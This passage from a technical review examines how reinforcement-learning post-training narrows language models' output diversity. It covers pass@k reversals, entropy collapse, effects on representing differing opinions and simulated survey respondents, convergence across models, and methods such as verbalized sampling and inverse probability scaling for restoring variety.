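Pass@k for a set of problems is the average of the problems' individual pass@k values. Suppose a varied model solves each of two problems on 30% of attempts, while a collapsed model always solves the first and never solves the second.

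| Attempts per problem | Varied model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The collapsed model is better for a user who wants one answer. With eight attempts at each problem, the varied model solves nearly twice as many, because the collapsed model gives the same answer each time.

This advantage depends on being able to recognize the right answer. A programmer can run each program against tests, and a proof checker can verify a proof. Without such a check, the user would have to choose among the eight answers, and a common mistake could easily outnumber a correct answer that appears 30% of the time.

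Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar reversal in real models by comparing them before and after RLVR on maths, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

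Yue and colleagues also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through RL training on maths problems. The table shows its results on 821 similar problems not used in training.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps and most of the loss in pass@256 came later, so stopping early would have kept much of the gain and avoided most of the loss.

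The RL-trained models rarely solved problems that the starting models couldn't. Over repeated attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, one base model solved 23. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a batch of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had but doesn't teach it new kinds of reasoning.

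When Yue and colleagues raised an RL-trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained lower than the base model's.

Base models didn't do better in every comparison, though. With 256 attempts per problem on MATH-500, versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained with six different RL algorithms each solved between one and six more of the 500 problems than the base model. The base model solved 96% of them, so there was little room for improvement.

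### How many successes are lucky guesses?

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that such guesses explain why base models appear to catch up. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They explain that rewarding right answers also favours sound reasoning, because sound reasoning produces right answers more often.

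However, this comparison covers only one pair of models and relies on a third, smaller model to judge the reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand, on grade-school maths problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems, and for 23 of the RL-trained model's 25. They found the same reversal in programming, where a program is unlikely to pass every test by luck. Lucky guesses may therefore explain much of the base models' advantage on contests with short numerical answers, but probably not all of it.

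### Can RL teach a model to solve new problems?

Ordinary RLVR gets little training signal from problems that are too hard for the model. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, GRPO gets no signal from them, just as when every answer is right.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles so that models couldn't have seen solutions before. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary RL made no progress.

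The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This helped at first, but it soon stopped helping, and the model produced almost no complete solutions. Next, they took a model that had trained for a while with partial credit and rewarded it only for complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its attempts succeeded. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

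The model may always have had a tiny chance of writing a correct program, but in practice it had learned to solve a new kind of puzzle. Learning this required a grader that could score partial progress, which is easier to provide for programs than for mathematical proofs.

Longer training may also help. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a study of prolonged RL in which a model improved at letter puzzles its base model did poorly on. Wen and colleagues note that ProRL also found a loss in pass@k, so longer training doesn't reliably prevent narrowing.

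Another option is to show the model a few solutions it wouldn't have found. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on five models. In each of three rounds, they gave a model up to 256 attempts per problem to find problems it could barely solve or couldn't solve. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then continued with RL. This raised average pass@256 on three sets of maths problems by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

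The teacher's solutions probably explain much of the improvement. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Together, these results suggest that RLVR often narrows the range of problems a model can solve because it reinforces only what the model already produces. Partial credit or new examples can remove that limit.

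### How early collapse can stop learning

The two-problem example also shows how a lack of variety can slow training. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to each problem. The varied model gives a mix of right and wrong answers 94% of the time, and GRPO can use the difference between them to improve the model. The collapsed model starts with higher accuracy, but it gives eight right answers to one problem and eight wrong answers to the other, so GRPO has no difference to use on either problem.

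Researchers usually track this narrowing with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a model's next token is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible token. A 70/30 choice has an entropy of 0.61, a 99/1 choice has an entropy of 0.06, and a certain choice has an entropy of 0. Entropy collapse is a steep fall in average entropy during training. In one run that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

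Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual improvement. The relationship between performance, R, and entropy fitted the formula

R = b − a·e^H,

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. Once entropy reaches zero, the formula predicts that performance can't rise above b − a.

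This fit alone can't show that low entropy causes the plateau. A model's entropy also falls as it learns which answers are right, and its progress may slow because it has already learned most of what it can from the training problems. Experiments that change entropy directly are better evidence.

- Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used an adjustable bonus to keep a model's entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and ended higher than in an ordinary run, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off.
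- The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared two sizes of entropy bonus in early experiments. The larger one prevented collapse more effectively and led to better test results.
- In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), test scores under GRPO stopped improving after about 175 steps, when entropy had almost run out. A method that kept entropy stable continued to improve.

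Sampling more answers per problem can also help a model keep improving during training. A correct answer with a probability of 1% is usually missing from a sample of 16 but has a 99% chance of appearing in a sample of 512. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a small model whose scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps of RL. With 16 answers per problem, its average maths score rose from 61.7 to 62.0 after 134 hours. With 512, it reached 62.9 in 123 hours. This small gain was in average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model could solve a wider range of problems.

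### When too much fine-tuning comes first

A model can also lose variety before RL begins. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned the small programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for different lengths of time, then gave each version the same RL training. They tested the models on 40 programming problems.

| Passes through the SFT examples | pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL |
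|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

A developer who chose the most accurate model after SFT would have chosen the one that did worst in RL. That model's pass@1 fell to about 2% by step 200 of RL. At that rate, a group of eight attempts has only a 15% chance of containing a correct one, so most groups provide no training signal.

The reversal didn't occur in a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which solved 35% to 41% of problems on the first try before RL. Its best pass@10 was between 86% and 89% however long the SFT had lasted. Aphale and Liu calculate that more than half of all groups of eight give no signal when accuracy is below 8.3%, and this model started well above that. The table may also overstate the effect on the smaller model. In a test with 128 answers per problem after RL, pass@10 was 60% for the version with the least SFT and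 55% for the one with the most.

### Which variety is worth keeping?

Lower entropy can be a good sign. The model in the earlier example gives correct answers A and B 50% and 30% of the time and a wrong answer, C, 20% of the time, so its entropy over whole answers is 1.03. If training removed C and kept the ratio of A to B, entropy would fall to 0.66 and every answer would be right. If training replaced B with A and left C alone, entropy would fall further, to 0.50, with no gain in accuracy.

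Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate these effects with the formula

H = h(p) + p · H_right + (1 − p) · H_wrong.

Here p is the chance of a right answer, h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be right, and the other two terms measure variety among the right answers and among the wrong ones. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six RL methods and found that entropy didn't predict which method would be most accurate. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but its models still solved 61% and 71% of the MATH-500 problems.

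Yu and colleagues also found higher entropy in failed solutions than in successful ones, so some of the entropy that training removes probably comes from errors. But the range of correct strategies also shrank in every trained model for which they could measure it. Models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems over many attempts, though Yu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

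Simply making a model more random can preserve the wrong kind of variety. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO suppressed unlikely but useful words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Adding a general entropy bonus made irrelevant words more common, and training broke down even sooner. When the researchers protected only the unlikely words that were still plausible under the model's predictions, training remained stable for 3,000 steps.

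The relationship between entropy and performance also varies between tasks. Jin and colleagues trained a model only on maths and compared its entropy with its test scores during training. Higher entropy went with somewhat better scores on AIME 2024 (a correlation of 0.42) but much worse scores on programming (−0.89). Because entropy and scores both change as training continues, these correlations don't show that one caused the other.

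*Long-MDR* (2026) treats a sustained fall in entropy as collapse only if the model's reward has also stopped improving. When this happens, training resumes from a version of the model saved before the collapse, with measures to encourage exploration.

### Learning from repeated choices

A model that makes one choice at a time and has access to its past results can explore without giving random answers. It can pick an option it has rarely tried, as upper-confidence-bound methods do.

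Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with 120 people on the Iowa Gambling Task. Players repeatedly draw cards from four decks, two of which offer larger immediate rewards but worse long-run returns than the other two. All five models did better than the human players, and all except GPT-4o performed nearly as well as standard bandit methods.

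In the last ten rounds, people divided their choices about equally between the two good decks, while each model favoured one of them. Both decks had the same expected return, so this did not put the models at a disadvantage. It could if the neglected deck improved later, but most of the models also did better than people on a card-sorting task that tests how well players adapt to changing rules.

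Another task closely resembled the light game. Players saw ten red and blue boxes and guessed the colour of the box that hid a coin. The models almost always chose the more common colour, even when the split was only 6 to 4. People did so less consistently, especially when the odds were close.

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) found that two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, learned much less. In one task, option A paid 6 points half the time, and option B paid 9 points whenever A paid nothing. B therefore paid an average of 4.5 points per trial, compared with 3 for A. Players saw what both options had paid after each of 100 choices, so they didn't need to explore.

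People chose B 65% of the time, while the models chose it 50% to 61% of the time, depending on the model and how it received the record of past results. When the record was an ordinary chat history, both models always picked the option that gave more points last time. Only 58% of people's choices fitted this rule. A player who always follows it chooses B about half the time, which looks like probability matching, and earns about 3.75 points per trial.

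Changing the temperature made very little difference. The models' weakness was relying too heavily on the latest result, and more random sampling wouldn't have corrected that.

The models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may behave differently. Neither study compared a post-trained model with its base version, so they can't show whether post-training helped or hurt. The Iowa task is also well known and may have appeared in the models' training data, although Li and colleagues changed its wording and payoffs to limit the effect of this.

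Low variety could be more harmful when many copies of a model choose at the same time. If 50 copies have the same information and favour the same option, they will learn only about that option. A doctor who has to treat 50 patients before seeing any results faces the same problem.

### Discoveries by post-trained systems

In 2026, heavily post-trained AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for many years, so a loss of variety between samples doesn't prevent discovery.

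This is compatible with the pass@k results. An open problem needs only one correct proof, and mathematicians or a proof checker can reject the failed attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds. A narrow model can succeed sooner if the approach it tries most often works.

A single attempt can also contain variety. During long reasoning, a model can try an approach, detect that it has failed and start another. Words such as "wait" often mark these changes, so the suppression that Huang and colleagues observed could reduce this variety as well.

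Developers can add further variety by giving agents different prompts, partial results or methods. Readers can't tell from a finished proof how much any of these contributed, or how many attempts failed.

Successful discoveries are also weak evidence about the problems a model missed. Someone who saw only the collapsed model's solution to the first problem in the pass@k example wouldn't know that the model could never solve the second. A more informative experiment would take two models with the same accuracy on a single attempt but different amounts of variety, give them the same computing budget, and count how many open problems each solved.

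## Does the loss of variety harm the representation of differing views?

Reasonable people disagree on moral and political questions, and no tool can check the answers the way a proof checker can check a solution to a maths problem. Whether a model that usually gives the same answer to such a question represents these people badly depends on how it is supposed to handle their disagreement.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to be pluralistic, meaning able to represent differing values and views:

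- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers in its reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular point of view when someone asks for it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

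Only distributional pluralism requires matching. Suppose 60% of a town's residents want to close the high street to cars and 40% don't. A hundred residents, split the same way, each ask a chatbot about the plan.

| What the model does | Residents who read the case for closing | Residents who read the case against | Residents who read the case for their own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always argues for closing | 100 | 0 | 60 |
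| Argues for closing in 60% of replies | 60 | 40 | 52 |
| Sets out both cases in every reply | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Argues for whichever side the resident requests | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The figures for the matching model are averages, and the last row assumes that all residents request their own side.

A resident who hasn't made up her mind is better off with a balanced reply than with a one-sided reply drawn at random. The random draw gives her the case for one side, and she can't tell that her neighbour got the case for the other. A balanced reply can also include the 60/40 split. Sorensen and colleagues suggest reporting the support for each view to avoid false balance, in which a fringe opinion looks as well supported as a common one.

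Matching is the right goal when each reply has to represent one person, for example when a researcher tests a questionnaire on simulated residents. Real respondents choose one answer, so a balanced reply is not useful there. But the developer has to choose which population to match, because a town that splits 60/40 may belong to a country that splits 30/70. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends stating whose judgements define success. A matching model will also express harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless its developer excludes them.

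### Simulated survey respondents

Jang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could stand in for survey respondents. They took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from OpinionQA, a collection based on Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They also created 100 personas, each specifying a person's race, sex, age, education, income and party. GPT-4o answered every question once as each persona, at a temperature of 1.

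The average total variation (TV) distance between the pooled answers and the real ones was 0.46. The researchers then dropped the personas and asked GPT-4o to estimate, in a single call, what share of people would choose each answer. This reduced the distance to 0.22.

Jang and colleagues paired 20 of the questions with each of five personas and repeated each of the 100 pairings 50 times to see how much the answers varied. In 57% of the pairings, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. A real person might do the same, but a persona with six traits describes many people, who don't all agree. If 60% of the people who fit a description support a policy, a persona that always supports it turns their 60/40 split into 100/0.

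The mix of personas doesn't seem to explain the problem. When the researchers drew a new set for each question from the people who had answered it, the distance was 0.48, which was not significantly different from the original result. Gaps in GPT-4o's knowledge don't explain the problem either. On the 25 questions where its direct estimates were worst, they were still closer to the real answers (0.34) than the personas' answers were (0.49).

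### Opinions before and after post-training

OpenAI hasn't released a base version of GPT-4o, so this experiment can't show whether post-training caused the problem. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 Pew questions about the economy. In simulated interviews, the models answered in their own words as a member of either the public or one of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants. Another model then sorted the replies into the survey's four answer options. In a separate test, the models directly estimated the share of people choosing each option. The table gives the average TV distance from the real answers.

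| Model | Interviews, base | Interviews, post-trained | Direct estimates, base | Direct estimates, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14B) | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 (32B) | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The post-trained models did worse than the base models in the interviews in all three pairs, and better at direct estimates in two. The base models weren't very accurate either. Guessing that people chose each option equally often would score 0.271, about the same as the base models scored in the interviews. But the base models clearly beat that guess on a measure that treats choosing a neighbouring option as a smaller error.

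Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured the differences between the six groups. The base models shrank these differences to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. A simulated group can therefore be both too uniform and too unlike other groups, as in a stereotype.

Training a model to predict individuals can make a group look more uniform. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested models on the World Values Survey. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B was right 50.3% of the time, and its answers had 1.22 times the spread of people's answers. Tulu 3's SFT of this model lowered that ratio by 0.63 but raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The most accurate model, a version of Tulu 3 fine-tuned further on the survey itself, was right 57.9% of the time, but its answers had half the spread of people's.

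The survey fine-tuning moved the model towards the most likely answer for each persona, as a maximizer would. This makes more individual predictions correct but hides disagreement among similar people.

Most of the other evidence also suggests that post-training makes models less representative. Sorensen and colleagues found that post-trained versions of older models, including Llama 2 and Gemma, matched people's survey answers less closely than the base versions did in almost every comparison. Karouzos and colleagues found that some of Olmo 3's largest losses of diversity were on questions about contested values. However, *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports that post-training brought OLMo-2's answers closer to people's on the World Values Survey, but further from them on two other sets of survey questions. So the effect depends partly on whose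 opinions the training data resemble.

### Can a model still argue the other side?

A model that favours one view could still serve people who hold another if it switches sides when they ask. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether one-sided training damages this ability. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, then asked them new questions, including some about work and family, which the training had not covered.

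With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question when the prompt didn't ask for a particular view. With more training, they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. Their ability to argue for the other side in their own words lasted longer, and some versions kept it after they had stopped picking that side's action, but it eventually declined too.

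Few of these failures were refusals. When Dierking and colleagues asked which action fitted the opposing value, the models usually got those questions wrong too. Training them only to recognize the matching action restored much of their ability to switch sides and left their default view mostly unchanged. A developer may therefore be able to keep a consistent default view while leaving other views available.

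Dierking and colleagues trained each model on a single value, while commercial post-training combines many goals. The experiment shows that one-sided training can cause this damage, but doesn't measure how much of the damage users of commercial models face.

### How one reward function favours the majority

Preference training can make a model one-sided even when its raters are divided, because it usually combines all their ratings into a single reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two replies, A and B, where 51% of raters prefer A. A model that only maximizes reward will always give A.

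The result depends on the strength of the KL penalty, as with the earlier 70/30 split of raters. The table shows how often the best policy gives A if the reference model gives both replies equally often.

| β | 51% of raters prefer A | 60% of raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Even when β is 1, the model matches the raters' preferences only if the reference model gives two competing replies equal probability. Xiao and colleagues show that the final odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If 60% of raters prefer A but the reference model gives B 80% of the time, the odds of A are 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. A then appears in only 27% of replies, so majority views can be underrepresented too. Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of replies from two real models and found that the reference model often gave one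 reply almost all of the pair's probability, even when the reward model's preference was weaker.

A single reward also discards information about who disagrees. If 60% of ratings favour A, the raters may all lean slightly towards it, or they may be split into two camps with firm, opposite views. The reward model learns the same average in both cases. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on how far a model trained on this average falls short of what is best for a group. The bound is higher for groups with more distinctive preferences and for groups that make up a smaller share of the raters.

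They illustrated the problem with film reviews. Most simulated raters cared only that the text was positive, and a minority cared only that it was concise. The trained model wrote positive text and ignored conciseness, although short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups. A minority can therefore lose out even when its wishes don't conflict with the majority's.

Real conflicts don't always produce a one-sided model. Suppose the residents in the high-street example rate three replies. Each side gives 1 point to its own case, 0 to the opposing case and 0.7 to a balanced reply. The average ratings are 0.6 for the case for closing, 0.4 for the case against and 0.7 for the balanced reply, so a model that maximizes reward will give the balanced reply every time. If both sides gave the balanced reply only 0.5 points, the model would argue for closing every time.

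How well a model represents differing views therefore depends on how much raters like balance. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that ordinary post-training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because longer chatbot replies typically include a few perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues warn that people's preference for assertive answers may work against this. Grief-Albert and colleagues cite evidence that post-trained models still underrepresent the range of human views on open, subjective questions.

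Raters also can't reward a reply that no model has written. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that several models gave replies so similar that common training methods struggled to learn people's differing preferences from them.

### How similar are different models?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, examined this similarity with 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. They collected 50 replies per request from each model at a temperature of 1, then scored how similar the replies were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. Replies from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. A user who consults a second model may therefore get less variety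 than she expects.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues' reference point was replies to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.11. But two replies to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they can score highly even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed replies from the original study and found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence to explain.

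The best-known example in the original study is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported two main groups of replies, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original replies, they found that 90% used a river and 3% used weaving. In their test of 15 more recent models, 81% of replies used a river.

People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study measured how often people make this comparison when given the same request, so the result can't show whether the models are less varied than their users.

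### What happens to people's writing and ideas

Some experiments have found less variety in the work people produce with AI, even though people can reject or rewrite the similar suggestions it gives them. Karouzos and colleagues cite Padmakumar and He, who found that writing with post-trained models made people's texts less diverse in content, and Anderson and colleagues, who found that people brainstorming with ChatGPT produced less distinct ideas. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Doshi and Hauser, who concluded that generative AI made individuals more creative but reduced the collective diversity of what they produced.

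Doshi and Hauser's result means that each writer can have a good reason to use the model even if readers end up with a less varied set of stories. Lone foragers face a similar conflict when they each choose the patch that looks best and it becomes crowded.

### When good advice for one person is poor advice for everyone

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B four times which shop to check first for a leather wallet, and it answered "Amazon" each time. This may be good advice for four different shoppers, since a large online shop can easily serve them all, although other shops lose business.

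Advice becomes less useful as more people follow it if they compete for the same reward. Suppose 100 people ask a model where to put a food stall. Customers spend $6,000 a day in the town square and $4,000 at the station, and the stalls at each place share the money equally. The square is the better choice for a new stall when the others are evenly divided. But if the model sends everyone there, each stall earns $60 and nobody serves the customers at the station. With 60 stalls in the square and 40 at the station, each earns $100. This split is an ideal free distribution, and a model that recommended the square in 60% of its replies would come close to it.

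The balanced reply that helped the undecided resident may not help the stallholders. If the model describes both places to everyone and notes that people spend more in the square, all 100 stallholders may still go to the square. They need different recommendations, or a way to find out where the others are going.

Stallholders can also correct bad advice by moving when they see a crowd, much as Harper's ducks spread out between two people throwing bread. Writers who enter a competition with the same plot can't do this, because they don't see each other's stories until it is too late to change their own. Sharing a favourite answer therefore does the most harm when people compete for a limited reward, can't see what others have chosen, and can't easily change their choice.

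The comparison with foraging fails for facts, because people can all use the same correct answer without depleting it. If 100 people ask for the safe dose of a medicine, they should all get the same correct number. Some answers become more useful when more people follow them, such as which side of the road to drive on.

Readers don't compete for opinions either. The hundredth resident to read the case for closing the high street can learn as much from it as the first, so competition is no reason for a model to vary the opinions it presents. A one-sided model is a problem because its readers miss the other case, which a balanced reply can give them.

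When a model gives everyone the same answer to a factual question, everyone can be wrong together. Suppose that answer A has a 70% chance of being right, and answer B is right otherwise. If the model gives A to all 100 users, there is a 30% chance that all of them are wrong. If it gives A to 70 users and B to 30, some will always be right, but the expected number of correct answers falls from 70 to 58. Users who each need the fact are therefore better off with A. A group of investigators who will later compare their results might prefer the split, because someone would then be working from the right answer. But they wouldn't need the split if the model gave everyone A with a stated confidence of 70% and named B as the alternative to check.

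## How can variety be restored, and at what cost?

Rescaling a model's probabilities can correct its confidence without changing its answers. To get different answers, a user has to change the sampling or the prompt, or use a model trained differently. Changing the sampling or prompt requires few resources, but still starts from the probabilities the model has after post-training.

### Raising the temperature

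At temperature T, the sampler divides the favourite token's lead over its rival by T. Researchers measure this lead in nats, where a lead of d nats means odds of e^d to 1. To turn such a lead into a 70/30 split, the temperature has to satisfy

d / T = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

A lead of 2 nats, a split of about 88/12, needs a temperature of about 2.4. In Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's lead was sometimes more than 14 nats, which would need a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's maximum temperature of 2 reduces a 14-nat lead to 7 nats, so the second answer still appears only about once in 1,100 replies.

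Allowing higher temperatures would create another problem, because temperature raises the chances of every unlikely token. Suppose that 1,000 irrelevant tokens each have a log-probability 30 nats below that of the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, they almost never appear. At 17, each is about 17% as probable as the most likely token, so together they are about 170 times as probable.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to sample from 100 stated distributions. For each distribution, they chose the temperature that brought the results closest to the correct distribution, which no real user could do. This removed only 19% of the error, measured as excess TV. Excess TV is the TV distance from the target minus the distance that a perfect sampler would show by chance.

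Springer and colleagues found that higher temperatures also made fine-tuned models' stories worse and that, beyond a certain point, further increases added no variety.

### Listing the options and drawing from the list

Some models can describe a distribution that they can't sample from. Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses this ability. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then draws one. For the food stalls, a model might list the town square at 60% and the station at 40%. A program would then generate a random number between 0 and 1 and choose the square if the number was below 0.6.

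The model shouldn't generate this random number itself, because Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's random numbers cluster near the middle of the range. An external random-number tool worked well in Foster's experiments.

Drawing correctly from a list helps only if the listed probabilities are right. GPT-4o usually listed the right probabilities when the prompt stated the target. On 24 survey questions with two to four options, Jang and colleagues also found that three open-weight models described public opinion better than they simulated it. Their descriptions had average TV distances of 0.18 to 0.20 from the real answers, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for simulated respondents. But the smaller model that Arabi and colleagues tested wrote probabilities with a median TV distance of 0.71 from the targets, about as far off as its samples. Researchers also can't check a model's description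 of a population's views unless someone has surveyed that population.

### Varying the prompt

A single list isn't enough for a simulation in which each person has to act on their own answer. For such cases, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the prompt from call to call, using four orders for the answer options, three phrasings of the question and three placements of the persona's description, for a total of 36 combinations.

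This reduced the TV distance between GPT-4o's simulated survey answers and the real ones from 0.46 to 0.36, without any extra calls. The differences between Democratic and Republican personas also followed the real differences more closely (a correlation of 0.68, up from 0.57), so the added variety wasn't just noise. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect.

The randomness again comes from outside the model, since a program picks the wording, but nothing ensures that the answers appear in the right proportions. The remaining error was 0.36, well above the 0.22 that GPT-4o achieved by describing the distribution in one call.

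### Dividing the reward by the answer's frequency

Training can change the probabilities themselves. In ordinary RL, the more common of two equally good answers tends to become even more likely because the model produces it more often. Sinha and colleagues counteract this with inverse probability scaling, which divides the reward for each answer by that answer's probability. In a batch with five copies of answer A, three of B and two of C, each correct A receives a reward of 1/0.5 = 2 and each correct B receives 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. The total reward is then 10 for the five As and 10 for the three Bs.

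Under this rule, an answer's score changes at a rate of

rᵢ − pᵢ · Σr,

where rᵢ is the answer's original reward, pᵢ is its probability and Σr is the sum of the rewards of all possible answers. In the example, Σr is 2, so A's first update is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Ordinary update | Update with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
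| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.4 |

Training stops changing the scores when each answer's probability equals its share of the total reward, rᵢ / Σr. Here, that means 50% A, 50% B and no C.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid answers, using the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B. The table shows the share of all valid answers that appeared at least once in the trained models' samples.

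| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding causes consistent with experimental results | 16% | 44% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes from a view of the top | 32% | 90% |
| Finding logical formulas that fit the data | 9.5% | 61% |

These scores count the valid answers found but don't penalize invalid ones, so they don't show whether individual replies became more or less accurate.

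In practice, the program estimates each answer's probability from a group of replies and sets a minimum for that estimate so that rare answers don't get enormous rewards. The results are sensitive to these choices. With a minimum of 0.2, the model found 44% of the valid answers to the first puzzle when trained on groups of 16 replies, but only 26% with groups of 32.

The program also has to detect when two replies give the same answer. If it compared only the exact wording of 16 different stories, it would assign each a frequency of 1/16 and multiply every reward by 16, without favouring rarer plots.

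### Equal shares for every good answer

With a KL penalty, equally rewarded answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues remove this bias with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold, τ, for a good reply. Replies below the threshold keep their ordinary reward, and every good reply, y, gets

R(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)),

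where z, the anchor, is the good reply that the reference model considers most likely. In effect, the rule gives a bonus to good replies that the reference model rarely produces.

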